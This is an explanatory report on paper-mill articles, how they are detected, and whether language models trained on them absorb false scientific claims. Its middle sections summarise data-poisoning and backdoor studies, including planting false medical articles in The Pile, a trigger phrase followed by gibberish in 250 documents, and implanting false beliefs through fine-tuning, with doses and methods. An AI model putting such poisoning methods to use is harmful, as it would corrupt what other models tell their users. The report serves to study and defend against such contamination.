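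Reference lists can also reveal a paper-mill article. *Analyzing the Evolution of Scientific Misconduct* (Bless, Waldis and colleagues, 2025) reports that mills sell citations as well as articles, so a paper may cite works unrelated to its subject. The screener found 1,690 papers that cite a 2007 article on animal communication, most of them inappropriately. Cabanac and colleagues describe an article on blockchain finance that cites nonexistent works. One of the invented references mentions a "counterfeit neural organization", presumably because somebody had run the reference list through the paraphrasing software too.

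Invented references are no longer a reliable sign of a paper mill, because chatbots also produce them for careless authors. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) checked 50 survey papers about AI that had not been selected as suspected mill articles, and judged 13 references in four of them to be fabricated.

### Duplicated and invented images

Many laboratory papers present their results as pictures. A western blot shows the amount of a protein as a dark band. A flow-cytometry plot shows thousands of cells as dots, positioned by how brightly each cell glows. A micrograph is a photograph taken through a microscope. A dark band doesn't show which protein it represents, so a mill can use the same blot in many articles, and may rotate, mirror, crop or stretch it first.

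Some specialists find duplicated images by eye. Software can search more widely. It divides a figure into panels, converts each panel into a set of numbers that changes little when somebody rotates or crops the picture, and looks for close matches in a collection of published images. A person then has to consider innocent explanations, such as that one team showed the same control experiment in two papers. But two unconnected teams cannot both have photographed the same cells as evidence about different genes. Richardson and colleagues built the clusters described in the previous section from duplicates of this kind.

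Cabanac and colleagues found that an article about monitoring patients after heart-valve surgery contained the circuit diagram of a water-leak detector, copied from an electronics website. Two other articles, one about pancreatitis in infants and one about sports injuries, shared a diagram from a 2008 Spanish doctoral thesis, with a Spanish label still on it. The researchers did not search images systematically, so these cases don't show how common such copying is.

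Image generators make searches for duplicated images less useful. If a mill generates a new blot for every article, there is no earlier copy to find. An editor has to look for traces of the generator or ask the authors for their original, uncropped image files.

### What remains in the training data

The table shows which of these signs would remain in a collection of abstracts, and which in a collection of full texts without images.

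| Sign | Abstract | Full text without images |
|---|---|---|
| Tortured phrase | Sometimes | Yes |
| Template wording | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong sequence | No | Only if it is in the main text or a table that survives conversion |
| Untraceable cell line | Sometimes | Yes |
| Unrelated citation | No | Only if the developer keeps the reference list |
| Duplicated image | No | No |

The claims remain in every case, and full texts usually keep the captions of the missing images too.

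Some biomedical models also learn from pictures. Microsoft trained BiomedCLIP, for example, on about 15 million captioned figures from PubMed Central. During training, the model receives a batch of images and captions and has to match them. The penalty is −log p, as in pretraining, but p is the probability of the right caption.

Suppose one batch contains the same blot twice, captioned once as gene A and once as gene B. Because the images are identical, the model can at best give each caption a probability of 0.5, for a penalty of about 0.69 per image. It can learn that the picture is a blot, but not to favour one gene over the other. A fabricated image that appears only once has no competing caption, so the model can learn the false description as easily as a true one. By this reasoning, newly generated images could mislead such a model more than recycled ones, although the calculation leaves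 out everything else in the training data.

### Can software tell from the wording?

Bless and colleagues compared the language of retracted papers with that of papers still in good standing. They collected 19,472 abstracts of retracted papers, plus the full text where they could get it, and the same number of highly cited papers from each year and field. Retracted papers in computer science overused phrases such as "becoming more and more" and "developed rapidly". Papers in good standing more often used cautious words such as "likely" and "ideally". The retracted papers were also more repetitive. The number of different nouns divided by the total number of nouns averaged 0.57 per document, compared with 0.68 for the others.

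The researchers then trained classifiers to recognise particular kinds of misconduct. They measured performance with the F1 score, which is close to 1 only if a classifier catches most true cases and raises few false alarms. The best score was 0.93 for paper-mill articles but only 0.80 for papers with falsified or fabricated data. This makes sense, because a text classifier can recognise how a mill writes but does not test whether the findings are true, and a false number can appear in an ordinary sentence.

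Bless and colleagues also screened 390,474 abstracts published between 1980 and 2024. One of their methods treats a collection of papers as a mixture of two kinds of writing:

mixture = (1 − α) × ordinary writing + α × writing typical of retracted papers

The mixture method estimates the share of suspect papers in a collection by finding the value that makes the collection's words most probable. Overall, the researchers' methods put 10% to 15% of papers in the suspect group, and their best classifier flagged up to 20%. These figures are not reliable estimates of fraud, because the mixture method still estimated a share of up to 15% when the researchers tested it on text that contained no retracted papers. An estimate of 10% to 15% could therefore be entirely error. The researchers recommend using the method only to follow trends. The classifier's yearly results did correlate with recorded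 mill retractions (0.79), but any two series that both rise over time will correlate to some extent.

The controls are a problem here too, because highly cited papers differ from routine ones in many ways. The classifier may partly have learned to tell successful research from obscure research. In *Pub-Guard-LLM*, Chen, Ayoobi and colleagues (2025) set a harder task, using 12,192 biomedical articles, roughly a quarter of which had been withdrawn for any reason. Their system read titles, abstracts and information about the authors, institutions and journals. It scored 0.69 on the general test and between 0.76 and 0.82 on articles about four cancers that the researchers had left out of its training. The information about authors and institutions improved the predictions but also introduced bias, which could count against honest researchers at little-known institutions.

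Markowitz (2026), in *Retractions Revisited*, used closer controls, matching 800 papers retracted for fraud with 800 others from the same journals and years, nearly all on the same topics. He wanted to see whether fraudulent papers were still harder to understand, as a 2016 study had found. His measure of obscurity combined five features: more jargon, more abstract language, more causal words such as "because", fewer positive words and lower readability.

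The fraudulent papers scored higher on average, by 0.27 standard deviations. This difference is small. If you picked one paper from each group at random, the fraudulent one would score higher about 58% of the time. The fraudulent papers were vaguer, with fewer adjectives, but contrary to the earlier study, they were easier to read, by 0.35 standard deviations. Markowitz suggests that the simple, formulaic prose of paper mills might explain this, though he calls the idea speculative.

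The study did not examine mill articles separately and may have left many out. Markowitz used AI models to sort retraction notices and told them not to count plagiarism or authorship problems as fraud. A mill article whose notice mentioned only a problem with its author list would therefore not be among the 800.

With the five features, a program classified 60.7% of the papers correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. With more than 100 features, it reached 71.6%, with a sensitivity of 75.1% and a specificity of 68.0%. If an editor used that program on 1,000 papers, 100 of them fraudulent, it would flag about 75 of the fraudulent papers and 288 genuine ones, so about four out of five flags would be wrong.

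### How language models change the signs

A chatbot can reword a copied passage without mangling its technical terms, so mills no longer need synonym software. Clausse and colleagues note that the number of articles flagged by the screener peaked between 2020 and 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The timing is consistent with mills switching to chatbots, although Hindawi's closure of journals and publishers' use of the phrase list could also have reduced the number of flagged articles. The list is public, so mills can check their manuscripts against it too.

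Chatbots also leave traces in articles. Glynn (2024), in *Suspected Undeclared Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Academic Literature*, collected 500 published articles and conference papers, most of them containing phrases apparently copied from a chatbot by mistake. Almost half referred to the date when the model's information ended. Nearly a third, including an article on lithium batteries, had an opening such as "Certainly, here is". Publishers had corrected very few. But these phrases can identify only people who do not read what they paste, many of whom may have done real experiments.

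A change in vocabulary is harder to remove but even less useful as evidence. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2025) found forms of "underscore" in 3.6% of open-access papers in PubMed Central in 2022 and about 20% in 2024. Its method cannot separate text that a chatbot wrote from text that it polished, or from text by people who have picked up its style. Many honest scientists use chatbots to improve their English, so a detector of AI writing would flag their papers along with those from mills.

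In 2021, Cabanac and colleagues used a detector of AI-generated text on a suspicious computing journal. It gave a score of at least 0.9 to 81% of the journal's quickly accepted abstracts, compared with 3% of a large sample from the same publisher. But it also gave that score to 36% of abstracts that Google Translate had translated from Chinese. The detector is now obsolete, but today's detectors also have to separate fabrication from the honest use of language software.

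Invented author names are a newer sign. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *The Ghost Couple*, asked 20 versions of the Claude, GPT and Gemini models to make up experts, and found that each family of models had names it used repeatedly. One version of Claude Sonnet from May 2025 used "Elena Vasquez" in 66% of its descriptions of a single expert, and often paired her with "Marcus Chen". The researchers then searched Zenodo, a repository where anyone can deposit a paper, and found 1,655 records listed as articles from two journals that do not exist, with Elena Vasquez as the most frequent author.

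The records carried publication dates from 2020 to 2023, but 99% of them entered the registry of digital identifiers in March or April 2026. A developer who kept only papers dated before ChatGPT to avoid AI-generated text would include many of these papers, unless they filtered by registration date.

These names are of limited use for finding paper-mill articles, because a mill's clients pay to have their own names on the paper. The names are also disappearing, with "Elena Vasquez" appearing in only 10% of Claude Opus 4.7's answers. In *The AI 'Ghosts' Contaminating Academic Publishing* (Maiberg, 2026), Brzozowski said that the names may become less reliable for identifying which model wrote a text, because text containing them is now entering the training data of other models.

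As writing style becomes a less reliable sign of a paper-mill article, checking text will depend more on facts, such as whether a sequence matches its gene, a cell line exists and a reference is real. These checks need the full text and an outside database, so they cannot work on a collection of abstracts. A careful mill can also pass them by looking up the right sequence and citing real papers. The text of such an article may be indistinguishable from honest work, and an editor would have to ask for the laboratory's raw data.

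## Can a small share of false papers change what a model says?

Researchers have changed models' output by making as little as 0.001% of the training text false. Most collections of biomedical papers probably contain a larger share of paper-mill articles. But the researchers concentrated their false text on a few medical topics or a single odd phrase, while mills publish on thousands of genes, drugs and materials. The effect of mill articles therefore depends on how many documents a model needs to learn a claim and on what its other training text contains about the subject.

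### How a model learns a fact

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) took partly trained versions of OLMo, the Allen Institute's first open model, and added 120 invented passages to the text used in the next part of training. One passage described a fictional government of Mars. The researchers compared showing the model a passage once, ten times word for word, and ten times with new wording. After every training step (one adjustment of the weights), they measured the probability the model gave to the correct ending of a sentence about the passage.

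Each time a fact appeared in the training text, the probability the model assigned to it rose almost at once, and the gain then faded as the model trained on other text. A model learns a fact only if the fact appears again before the previous gain has disappeared. Chang and colleagues use this to explain why models learn little about subjects that few documents mention.

Exact repetition produced larger gains than rewording, but those gains faded faster, so the two methods ended up about equal. With reworded passages, the model did almost as well on a paraphrase of the fact as on the original sentence. A model with 7 billion parameters (weights) gained more from each appearance than one with 1 billion.

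*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) also found that the number of times a fact appears in the training text strongly predicts whether the model can recall it. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) describes an experiment that suggests the relationship is causal. When researchers removed the documents about a fact before training, the model's accuracy on that fact fell.

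Paper mills reuse templates, but they usually change the gene, the cancer or both. The claim that gene A promotes cancer B may therefore appear in only one or two articles, and a model may barely learn it. But the pattern "this gene promotes this cancer" appears thousands of times. A model could retain almost none of the individual claims and still become too likely to generate the claim that an unfamiliar gene promotes cancer. This is a prediction based on how training works, and the experiments below did not test it.

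### When documents disagree

Claims about little-studied genes are the easiest to distort, because there are few sound papers to outweigh the false ones. The kind of error matters as well as the number of articles. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The score was the probability the model gave to the correct solution, as a share of the total it gave to that solution and all the possible wrong ones. A model that reproduced the frequencies in the text would score 50%.

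When the errors were random, the correct solutions scored 59% in a model with 86 million parameters. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, the correct solutions scored 48.8%, slightly under 50% mainly because the false solutions were shorter. So the model partly filtered out random errors but not consistent ones. However, smaller models did not filter out even random errors, and the correct solutions scored 55.6% when the errors followed one simpler false rule.

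Articles from one mill template, all reporting that a compound shrinks tumours, resemble errors that follow a consistent rule more than random errors. False claims may also be harder for a model to filter out in biology than in arithmetic. A model can learn a method of multiplication that works for every problem, and random errors do not fit it, but it has no such method for working out whether a particular molecule promotes stomach cancer.

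The way a chatbot chooses its words can enlarge a small majority. In the earlier example of ten honest articles and ten from a mill, the model gave "shrinks" a probability of 75%. A chatbot that picks words at random according to their probabilities will answer "shrinks" three times in four, while one that always picks the most probable word will give that answer every time. *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025) describes both outcomes for contradictory training text. Always picking the most probable word also helps on well-studied subjects, because a false answer with a probability of 10% would never appear.

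Writing style can also affect which of two conflicting claims a model favors. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) further trained the open model Llama 2 on biographies of invented people. Each person had two conflicting sets of details, written in different styles. The researchers then counted how often the model gave each version the higher probability.

| Comparison | Share of tests won by the first style |
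|---|---|
| Scientific report against novel | 61.8% |
| Scientific report against social media | 59.1% |
| Newspaper against scientific report | 50.3% |
| Good spelling against poor spelling | 59.5% |

A mill article would have this advantage over a blog post that contradicts it, but not over a genuine paper, which uses the same formal style. The biographies were artificial and the training was short, so the percentages may not hold for pretraining on real text.

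### False medical articles in The Pile

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested how false medical text in training data affects what a model says. Data poisoning means deliberately placing false or harmful text in training data to change a model's output. The researchers altered The Pile, a public collection of training text that includes PubMed abstracts and full papers from PubMed Central, and trained their own models on the altered version.

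According to the technology news site TechSpot, the researchers chose 20 topics in each of three fields: general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. These topics appeared more than 14 million times in the Pile, in about 4.5% of its documents. The researchers used GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to write 50,000 false articles, averaging 600 tokens, that contradicted accepted medical practice. NYU Langone, the hospital system where the team's leader works, gives the example of a fabricated study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia. The researchers planted false articles about some topics and left others alone for comparison.

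According to the supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, the researchers trained seven models with 1.3 billion parameters on 31.4 billion tokens. False articles supplied 0.5% or 1% of the tokens for six of these models, and the seventh trained on clean text. The researchers also trained models with 4 billion parameters on 104.7 billion tokens, and tried smaller shares of false articles.

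The researchers tested the models by giving them short openings to complete, such as the name of a disease followed by "treatment". Clinicians read hundreds of the completions and judged whether they could harm a patient. The models trained on false text produced harmful completions more often, including on topics that the false articles did not cover.

The smallest dose with a statistically significant effect was 0.001% of the training tokens, which for the larger model was about 1 million tokens, or roughly 1,700 articles. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a later review, reports a 4.8% increase in harmful completions at this dose. TechSpot reports that more than 7% of answers contained wrong information, but does not give the rate for the clean model.

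### Why standard tests missed the damage

The poisoned models did as well as the clean ones on five standard medical tests. These included 1,273 questions from MedQA, which uses medical licensing exams, and 4,183 from MedMCQA, which uses Indian entrance exams. The poisoned models also completed everyday passages as well as the clean ones did.

Most exam questions are not about the poisoned topics, so a model could give worse answers on those topics without a visible drop in its total score. Models this small also probably score only slightly above guessing on medical exams, which leaves little room for poisoning to lower the result. For both reasons, a good score is weak evidence that a model has not absorbed false claims.

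Alber and colleagues tried three common remedies. They told the poisoned model to follow the best medical evidence, gave it a relevant PubMed abstract, and trained it further on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None significantly reduced the harmful output. But the model, unlike a commercial chatbot, had not been trained to follow instructions, so this was not a fair test of the first two remedies.

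Checking the model's output worked better. The researchers broke each answer into simple statements, such as "this drug treats this disease", and looked them up in a database of medical relationships. This caught 91.9% of harmful passages, but about one in five flagged passages was harmless.

The same method would be much less useful against paper mills, because its database contains relationships extracted automatically from PubMed abstracts and PubMed Central. The database could therefore include a relationship that a mill invented, and the check would then confirm it. The study also classed PubMed as "stable", meaning hard for outsiders to fill with misinformation, because its articles go through peer review. But mills sell articles that have already passed peer review, so those articles can get into PubMed.

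Mill articles also differ from the planted ones in the kind of false claim they make. Alber's team wrote falsehoods that could injure a patient, and clinicians can recognise those. A typical mill article reports that a little-known RNA molecule speeds up the growth of cancer cells. If a model had repeated this claim, the clinicians would have had no reason to mark the answer as harmful, and many would not have known that it was false.

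In the study, the team attacked its own models, which were far smaller than today's commercial ones, although NYU Langone describes the study as an attack on popular models such as GPT-4 and LLaMA 2.

### A fixed number of documents

If the effect of false text depends on its share of the training data, the same number of false documents does less harm in a larger training set. Alber's team assumed this when they estimated that a similar attack on a model trained on 2 trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles.

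Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found otherwise for a different kind of attack. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger models proportionally more text, up to 260 billion tokens. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a particular phrase came before random gibberish, to test whether the trained model would write gibberish after the phrase and normal text otherwise.

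At every model size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens, less than a sixth of the lowest share that affected Alber's models. The number of documents also mattered more than their share of the training data when the researchers used a phrase that made a model switch from English to German. In that test, further training on clean text weakened the effect. The researchers did not test whether the effects survive the later training that turns a model into a chatbot.

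The trigger phrase appeared nowhere in the clean text, so adding more clean text gave the model no examples of ordinary writing after it. A false claim about aspirin is different, because a larger collection also contains more sound papers about aspirin. A false claim about a gene that only paper mills have studied is closer to the trigger phrase, because nothing else in the collection contradicts it.

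Implanting false beliefs generally took more documents. For *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), researchers trained the open model Qwen3-8B further on 40 false facts. Its belief rate, roughly how often it accepted a false fact as true, was 0.08 with one document per fact, 0.28 with 100 and 0.32 with 500. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that implanting a false fact typically took 2,000 to 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, and that less plausible facts took more.

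| Study | Planted text | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alber and colleagues | Harmful medical claims | About 1,700 articles (0.001% of tokens) | Slightly more harmful answers |
| Souly and colleagues | Phrase followed by gibberish | 250 documents | Gibberish after the phrase |
| *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* | False facts | 100 documents per fact | Belief rate of 0.28 |
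| *Believe It or Not* | False facts | 2,000 to 10,000 documents | False fact typically takes hold |

The last two studies started with trained models, which had already learned information that conflicted with some of the false facts. They also measured different things, so the table gives only a rough idea of scale. Still, a model should need fewer documents to learn a plausible claim that conflicts with nothing it has learned than to learn an implausible one, and mill articles usually make plausible claims.

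### What the numbers mean for mill articles

Taylor and colleagues collected 106 billion tokens for Galactica, including 28 billion from PubMed abstracts and PubMed Central. They removed low-impact journals from their Semantic Scholar papers but did not apply that filter to the PubMed tokens. If 2% of the PubMed tokens came from paper mills, that would be 0.56 billion tokens, or 0.53% of the whole collection, which is about 530 times Alber's lowest effective dose.

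The comparison is misleading because the 0.56 billion tokens would not all support the same claim. The next table divides them equally among different numbers of claims.

| False claims | Tokens per claim | Share of the collection | Multiple of the 0.001% dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 560 million | 0.53% | 530 |
| 100 | 5.6 million | 0.0053% | 5.3 |
| 1,000 | 560,000 | 0.00053% | 0.53 |
| 20,000 | 28,000 | 0.000026% | 0.026 |

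If mills spread their articles evenly across 20,000 genes, roughly the number of human genes that code for proteins, each gene would get about three full papers and 21 abstracts, with about a fortieth as many tokens as Alber's dose. But Alber's dose covered more than one false statement, so the amount needed for a single claim may be lower than the table suggests.

Paper mills produce more articles on some claims than on others. A PubMed Central paper averages about 7,700 tokens in Galactica's collection, so around 140 full papers on one claim would make up 0.001% of the collection's tokens. Few claims about a single gene and a single cancer are likely to have that many mill articles, but broader claims might well, such as the claim that a whole family of RNA molecules drives the growth of a cancer.

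For Dolma 3, the much larger collection behind Olmo 3, the same share would take about 6,200 academic papers of average length. If the number of documents matters instead, a few hundred might be enough in either collection. The experiments do not settle which rule applies to false scientific claims, but competition between documents suggests that the answer depends on the subject. The ratio of false to sound papers should matter most where sound papers contradict the mill's claims, while on other subjects there only have to be enough false articles for the model to learn from.

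The risk that a model will learn false claims is probably greatest on subjects with hundreds of paper-mill articles and not many more sound ones. Research on microRNAs and long non-coding RNAs in cancer is a likely example, given its high retraction rates. The risk may be lower for the most obscure genes, because a false claim about one may appear in too few articles for a model to learn it, even if no sound papers contradict it. The risk is probably also lower for aspirin, where sound papers vastly outnumber false ones.

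Repetition in Galactica's training would have affected how well it learned mill claims. Taylor's team trained the model on the collection several times. They removed duplicated text only where whole paragraphs matched, so a template paragraph with a different gene name would have stayed.

### Can a model learn which sources to trust?

Pretraining text often has no label showing its source. If developers add labels, a model can learn that some sources are more useful than others. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, showed this with invented biographies. One eighth of their training tokens described people who each appeared 100 times. The rest were "junk" about people drawn from a pool of 100 million, most of whom never appeared.

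The junk reduced the amount that models stored about the people in the useful biographies by a factor of up to 20. With longer training, the reduction shrank to a factor of 3 when each useful biography appeared 300 times, and 1.3 when each appeared 1,000 times. Junk that repeated the same 1,000 people did no harm.

Allen-Zhu and Li then put the same special token in front of every useful biography. This reduced the 20-fold loss to a twofold one, and with 300 appearances the loss disappeared. The models had no explanation of the token and learned from the text itself to prioritize storing the biographies that had it.

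This experiment measured how much memory a model lost to junk, not whether it learned false claims. The junk did not contradict the useful biographies, which differed from it in being repeated. One-off mill articles about thousands of different genes resemble the junk because they are not repeated, but so do honest papers on obscure subjects. Mill articles also make up far less than seven eighths of any scientific collection, so they should use up much less of a model's memory.

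Later studies used real web pages, with the page's address as the label. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) found that putting the address before each document made training more efficient, mainly because it grouped documents from the same source. The last part of training omitted the addresses so that the finished model could work without them. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match one trained without them on 100 billion. Labels with a quality score or a topic made no noticeable difference.

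Training with labels can also make a model do worse on short prompts that give little context. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found this using artificial text. A brief question about a gene could be such a prompt, but the study did not test scientific questions.

These studies measured how efficiently models learn, not whether they reject false claims. Li and colleagues came closer to testing rejection in a second experiment. They began each biography with the name of an invented newspaper and made one of two groups of newspapers agree with most of the other training text. When the two groups disagreed about new people, the model favoured the group that had agreed with the majority. The researchers could also erase or reverse the model's preference for newspaper style over novels by changing which style agreed with the rest of the text.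 A model can therefore learn to rely on a source based on how often that source agrees with other text.

Learning to rely on the journal may make a model more likely to believe fabricated papers in reputable journals. Most articles in a good journal agree with the wider literature, so the model would trust the journal's mill articles as much as the rest. Journal labels would help more with a journal full of mill articles, like the one where the cancer classifier flagged 67% of papers. Even then, the model would need other text that contradicts those articles. If they concern genes that nobody else has studied, the training text contains nothing that would teach the model to distrust the journal.

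A label based on a web address may not even identify the journal. Every article in PubMed Central comes from the same site, so the label would group a mill article with millions of genuine papers. A developer would have to label mill articles individually, and could label only those that someone had already caught.

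## Do models repeat false findings from their training text?

Models do repeat errors that entered their training text by accident, but the clearest example is a nonsense phrase rather than a false finding. Studies of retracted papers are more relevant. Models in these studies often accepted a claim from a retracted paper or failed to recognise the retraction, but researchers could not tell from these tests where a model had learned the claim. To measure what a model learned in training, researchers also have to stop it from looking things up, usually by running it without web search.

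### A nonsense phrase

"Vegetative electron microscopy" does not exist, but by April 2025 Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing the phrase. In *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025) trace it to two unrelated mistakes.

The first error came from two 1950s papers in the journal *Bacteriological Reviews*, which printed its text in two columns. When the papers were digitised, the software read across the gap between the columns and joined "vegetative" in one to "electron" in the other. The second was probably a translation error. In Farsi, the words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and two Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019 used the nonsense phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" in their English abstracts and captions.

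The phrase is also linked to paper mills. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* reports that a Russian chemist noticed it in a 2022 paper about removing ibuprofen from wastewater. The paper matched a Farsi advertisement for author places posted on Telegram that year. Springer Nature retracted the paper in 2024. Elsevier had published a different paper containing the phrase, and at first defended the wording as shorthand for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", but later issued a correction.

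Snoswell's team at Queensland University of Technology gave language models snippets of the 1950s papers to see how the models would continue them. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, consistently produced the nonsense phrase, but the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. In one test of a GPT-3.5 model, the 17 most likely completions all contained the phrase. GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 still produced it.

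The team compared public information about the models' training data and concluded that GPT-3 most likely picked up the phrase from Common Crawl. This was possible only because OpenAI had named Common Crawl in its paper on GPT-3, according to Freethink's *AI thinks "vegetative electron microscopy" is real*. The conclusion is plausible, but outsiders cannot search GPT-3's training text to confirm it. GPT-3 was also more than 100 times larger than GPT-2, so it may have retained a rare phrase that a smaller model would not have.

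These tests show that models learned a phrase, not a fabricated result. The phrase names a method that does not exist, but it contains no claim about a gene, a drug or a material. The prompts also came from the 1950s papers, so a model that had memorised the faulty scan would complete them with the phrase even if it never used the phrase elsewhere.

It is also unclear how many of the 22 papers contain the phrase because of a chatbot. The 2017 and 2019 papers appeared before GPT-3. Most of the papers investigators first found had authors in Iran, so some later ones may repeat the translation error.

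A phrase this strange is easy to study because it has no legitimate use. But a false claim that a gene promotes stomach cancer uses the same words as a true one, so a completion test could not show whether the claim came from a paper mill. The test also works only for errors that somebody has already noticed.

### Claims from retracted papers

Researchers can use retracted papers to test whether models repeat findings as well as phrases. In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, in September 2024. From 56,705 retracted or doubtful papers, they chose those with the most attention in the news, on Wikipedia and on social media, because the model's training text was more likely to cover the problems with these papers. Journals had retracted most of the 217 papers in the final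 set, and the rest had corrections, formal warnings or public criticism.

The researchers gave the model each paper's title and abstract and asked it to grade the paper's research quality from one star to four, using the guidelines of Britain's national research assessment. They did this 30 times per paper. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 73% of the papers averaged between three stars ("internationally excellent") and four ("world leading"). Only eight papers first drew serious criticism after the model's training data ended, so the model's age does not explain these results. Thelwall told Khedkar, in *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles*, that his team did not ask about retractions directly "because that's not what a user would do".

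The researchers also mistakenly submitted two papers with retraction notices in place of their abstracts, which averaged 1.01 and 1.13 stars. The model gave very low grades when the prompt contained a retraction notice, but mostly high ones when it would have had to remember the retraction.

In a second test, the researchers asked the model ten times whether each of 61 claims from retracted papers was true. They left out papers that journals had retracted only for duplicate publication or ethical violations.

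| Response to the claim | Share of 610 responses |
|---|---|
| True or likely to be true | 43.8% |
| Consistent with research | 9.5% |
| Partly true, or true in some contexts | 13.0% |
| Controversial | 4.8% |
| Uncertain | 6.2% |
| Not true or not established | 14.6% |
| Not supported by research | 7.0% |
| False | 1.1% |

The first three rows add up to about two thirds, the result that Thelwall and colleagues emphasise. Without the "partly true" responses, the figure is 53%. The model affirmed 12 of the claims all ten times, including the claim that *Acinonyx kurteni* is the earliest known species of cheetah. The species was described from a single fossil, which turned out to be a forgery, and the journal retracted the paper in 2012.

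The model consistently doubted five claims, three of them about Covid-19. It may have learned to doubt those three from the large amount of text about false Covid-19 claims, or OpenAI may have trained it to be careful about the subject. Neither would lead it to doubt the claims in most paper-mill articles.

The test does not show that the model learned the claims from the retracted papers. A retracted claim can be true, and sound papers may support it. The test also included no claims from sound papers, so there is no baseline. If the model would answer yes to two thirds of all plausible scientific statements, the result would reflect a tendency to agree. Even the cheetah answer could be a guess. *Acinonyx* is the scientific name of the cheetah's genus, so a model whose training text never mentioned the forged fossil could easily agree that *Acinonyx kurteni* was an early cheetah.

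### Can a model recognise a retracted paper?

In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) asked three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run offline, whether articles had been retracted. He used 161 papers from the earlier set that journals had retracted before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training data ended. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B recognised 29 of the retractions (18%), Google's Gemma 3 27B recognised 25 (16%), and DeepSeek R1 70B recognised 19 (12%). Each model classified the rest as not retracted.

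These figures may understate what the models had learned, because the prompt restricted their answers to the title and abstract. The models often replied that the text provided contained no sign of a retraction. A model following the instruction would give this answer even if it had learned about the retraction in training. A better prompt would contain only the title and a question about what happened to the paper after publication.

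The models had learned something about the retractions, or at least about the subjects of the papers. All three recognised the same 14 papers, compared with about 0.5 expected if they had answered independently. Their explanations of why the journals had retracted the papers were usually at least partly wrong.

Thelwall also tested the models on 34,070 sound articles from eight MDPI journals. The three models together produced 55 false claims of retraction when given the full text and 28 when given only the title and abstract. About half of the full-text replies contained no usable answer, but the error rate among the rest was only 0.11%.

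That rate is less impressive than it looks, because a model that always answered "no" would raise no false alarms. The 161 retracted papers were also famous and often controversial, while most of the MDPI articles were ordinary. A model that associated controversial subjects with retraction would do well on this comparison without knowing anything about any particular paper.

Chatbots can raise many more false alarms when the sound papers are by the same author as the retracted ones. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test of 21 chatbots on papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with more retractions than anyone else. Some of the chatbots may have searched the web. On average, they found fewer than half of his retracted papers and wrongly flagged almost 18% of his sound ones. They flagged about 4.5% of papers by other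 authors called J. Boldt, so their answers apparently depended partly on his reputation.

Recognising a retraction is different from rejecting a finding. A model could fail to connect a retraction notice with a title but still have learned from later studies that the claim was false. It could also describe the retraction correctly when asked about it, yet repeat the claim when answering another question.

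Results for famous papers may not apply to paper-mill articles. Journals have not retracted most suspected mill articles, so a model usually has no retraction to learn about. But a model may also have fewer chances to learn the claims in a typical mill article, because they may appear only in the article and a few papers that cite it, while the findings of famous papers also appear in news reports, on Wikipedia and in social media posts.

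### A fairer set of questions

No one appears to have published a set of questions based on paper-mill articles and matched sound papers. In the closest study, *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) wrote one question for each of 93 retracted papers and 20 sound papers in stem-cell research. The sound papers came from the same journals and years as the first 20 retracted papers. Each question began "Which study concludes that" and ended with the paper's main finding.

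ChatGPT-4o based its answer on a retracted paper for 74 of the 93 questions and mentioned a retraction in about half of its answers. Grok 3 used a retracted paper for 69 questions and mentioned a retraction for 32. DeepSeek-V3 used only one retracted paper and invented references for 82 questions. Grok gave the right title for 16 of the 20 sound papers, and DeepSeek gave none. ChatGPT identified eight of the first ten sound papers, and for the second ten it described the findings and supplied relevant links.

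ChatGPT and Grok therefore found retracted papers about as often as sound ones. But a model can answer a question that begins "Which study concludes that" by giving a title, so the questions did not test whether it accepted the finding. The links also suggest that ChatGPT may have searched the web, in which case its answers did not come from its weights alone.

A better set of questions would include several versions of each claim. Suppose a paper-mill article reports that gene A promotes stomach cancer. Researchers could ask the model, in separate conversations, whether gene A promotes stomach cancer, whether gene A suppresses it, and whether gene Z, which no paper has linked to the disease, promotes it.

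| What the model accepts | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The claim and its opposite equally often | It tends to agree with any plausible statement |
| The claim more often than its opposite, but no more often than the claim about gene Z | It has learned that papers usually report that genes promote cancer |
| The claim more often than either alternative | It has learned something about gene A and stomach cancer |

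The second result would fit the earlier prediction that a model may learn the pattern of mill articles without retaining their individual claims. Without the question about gene Z, researchers might miss this and conclude that the model had learned thousands of separate claims.

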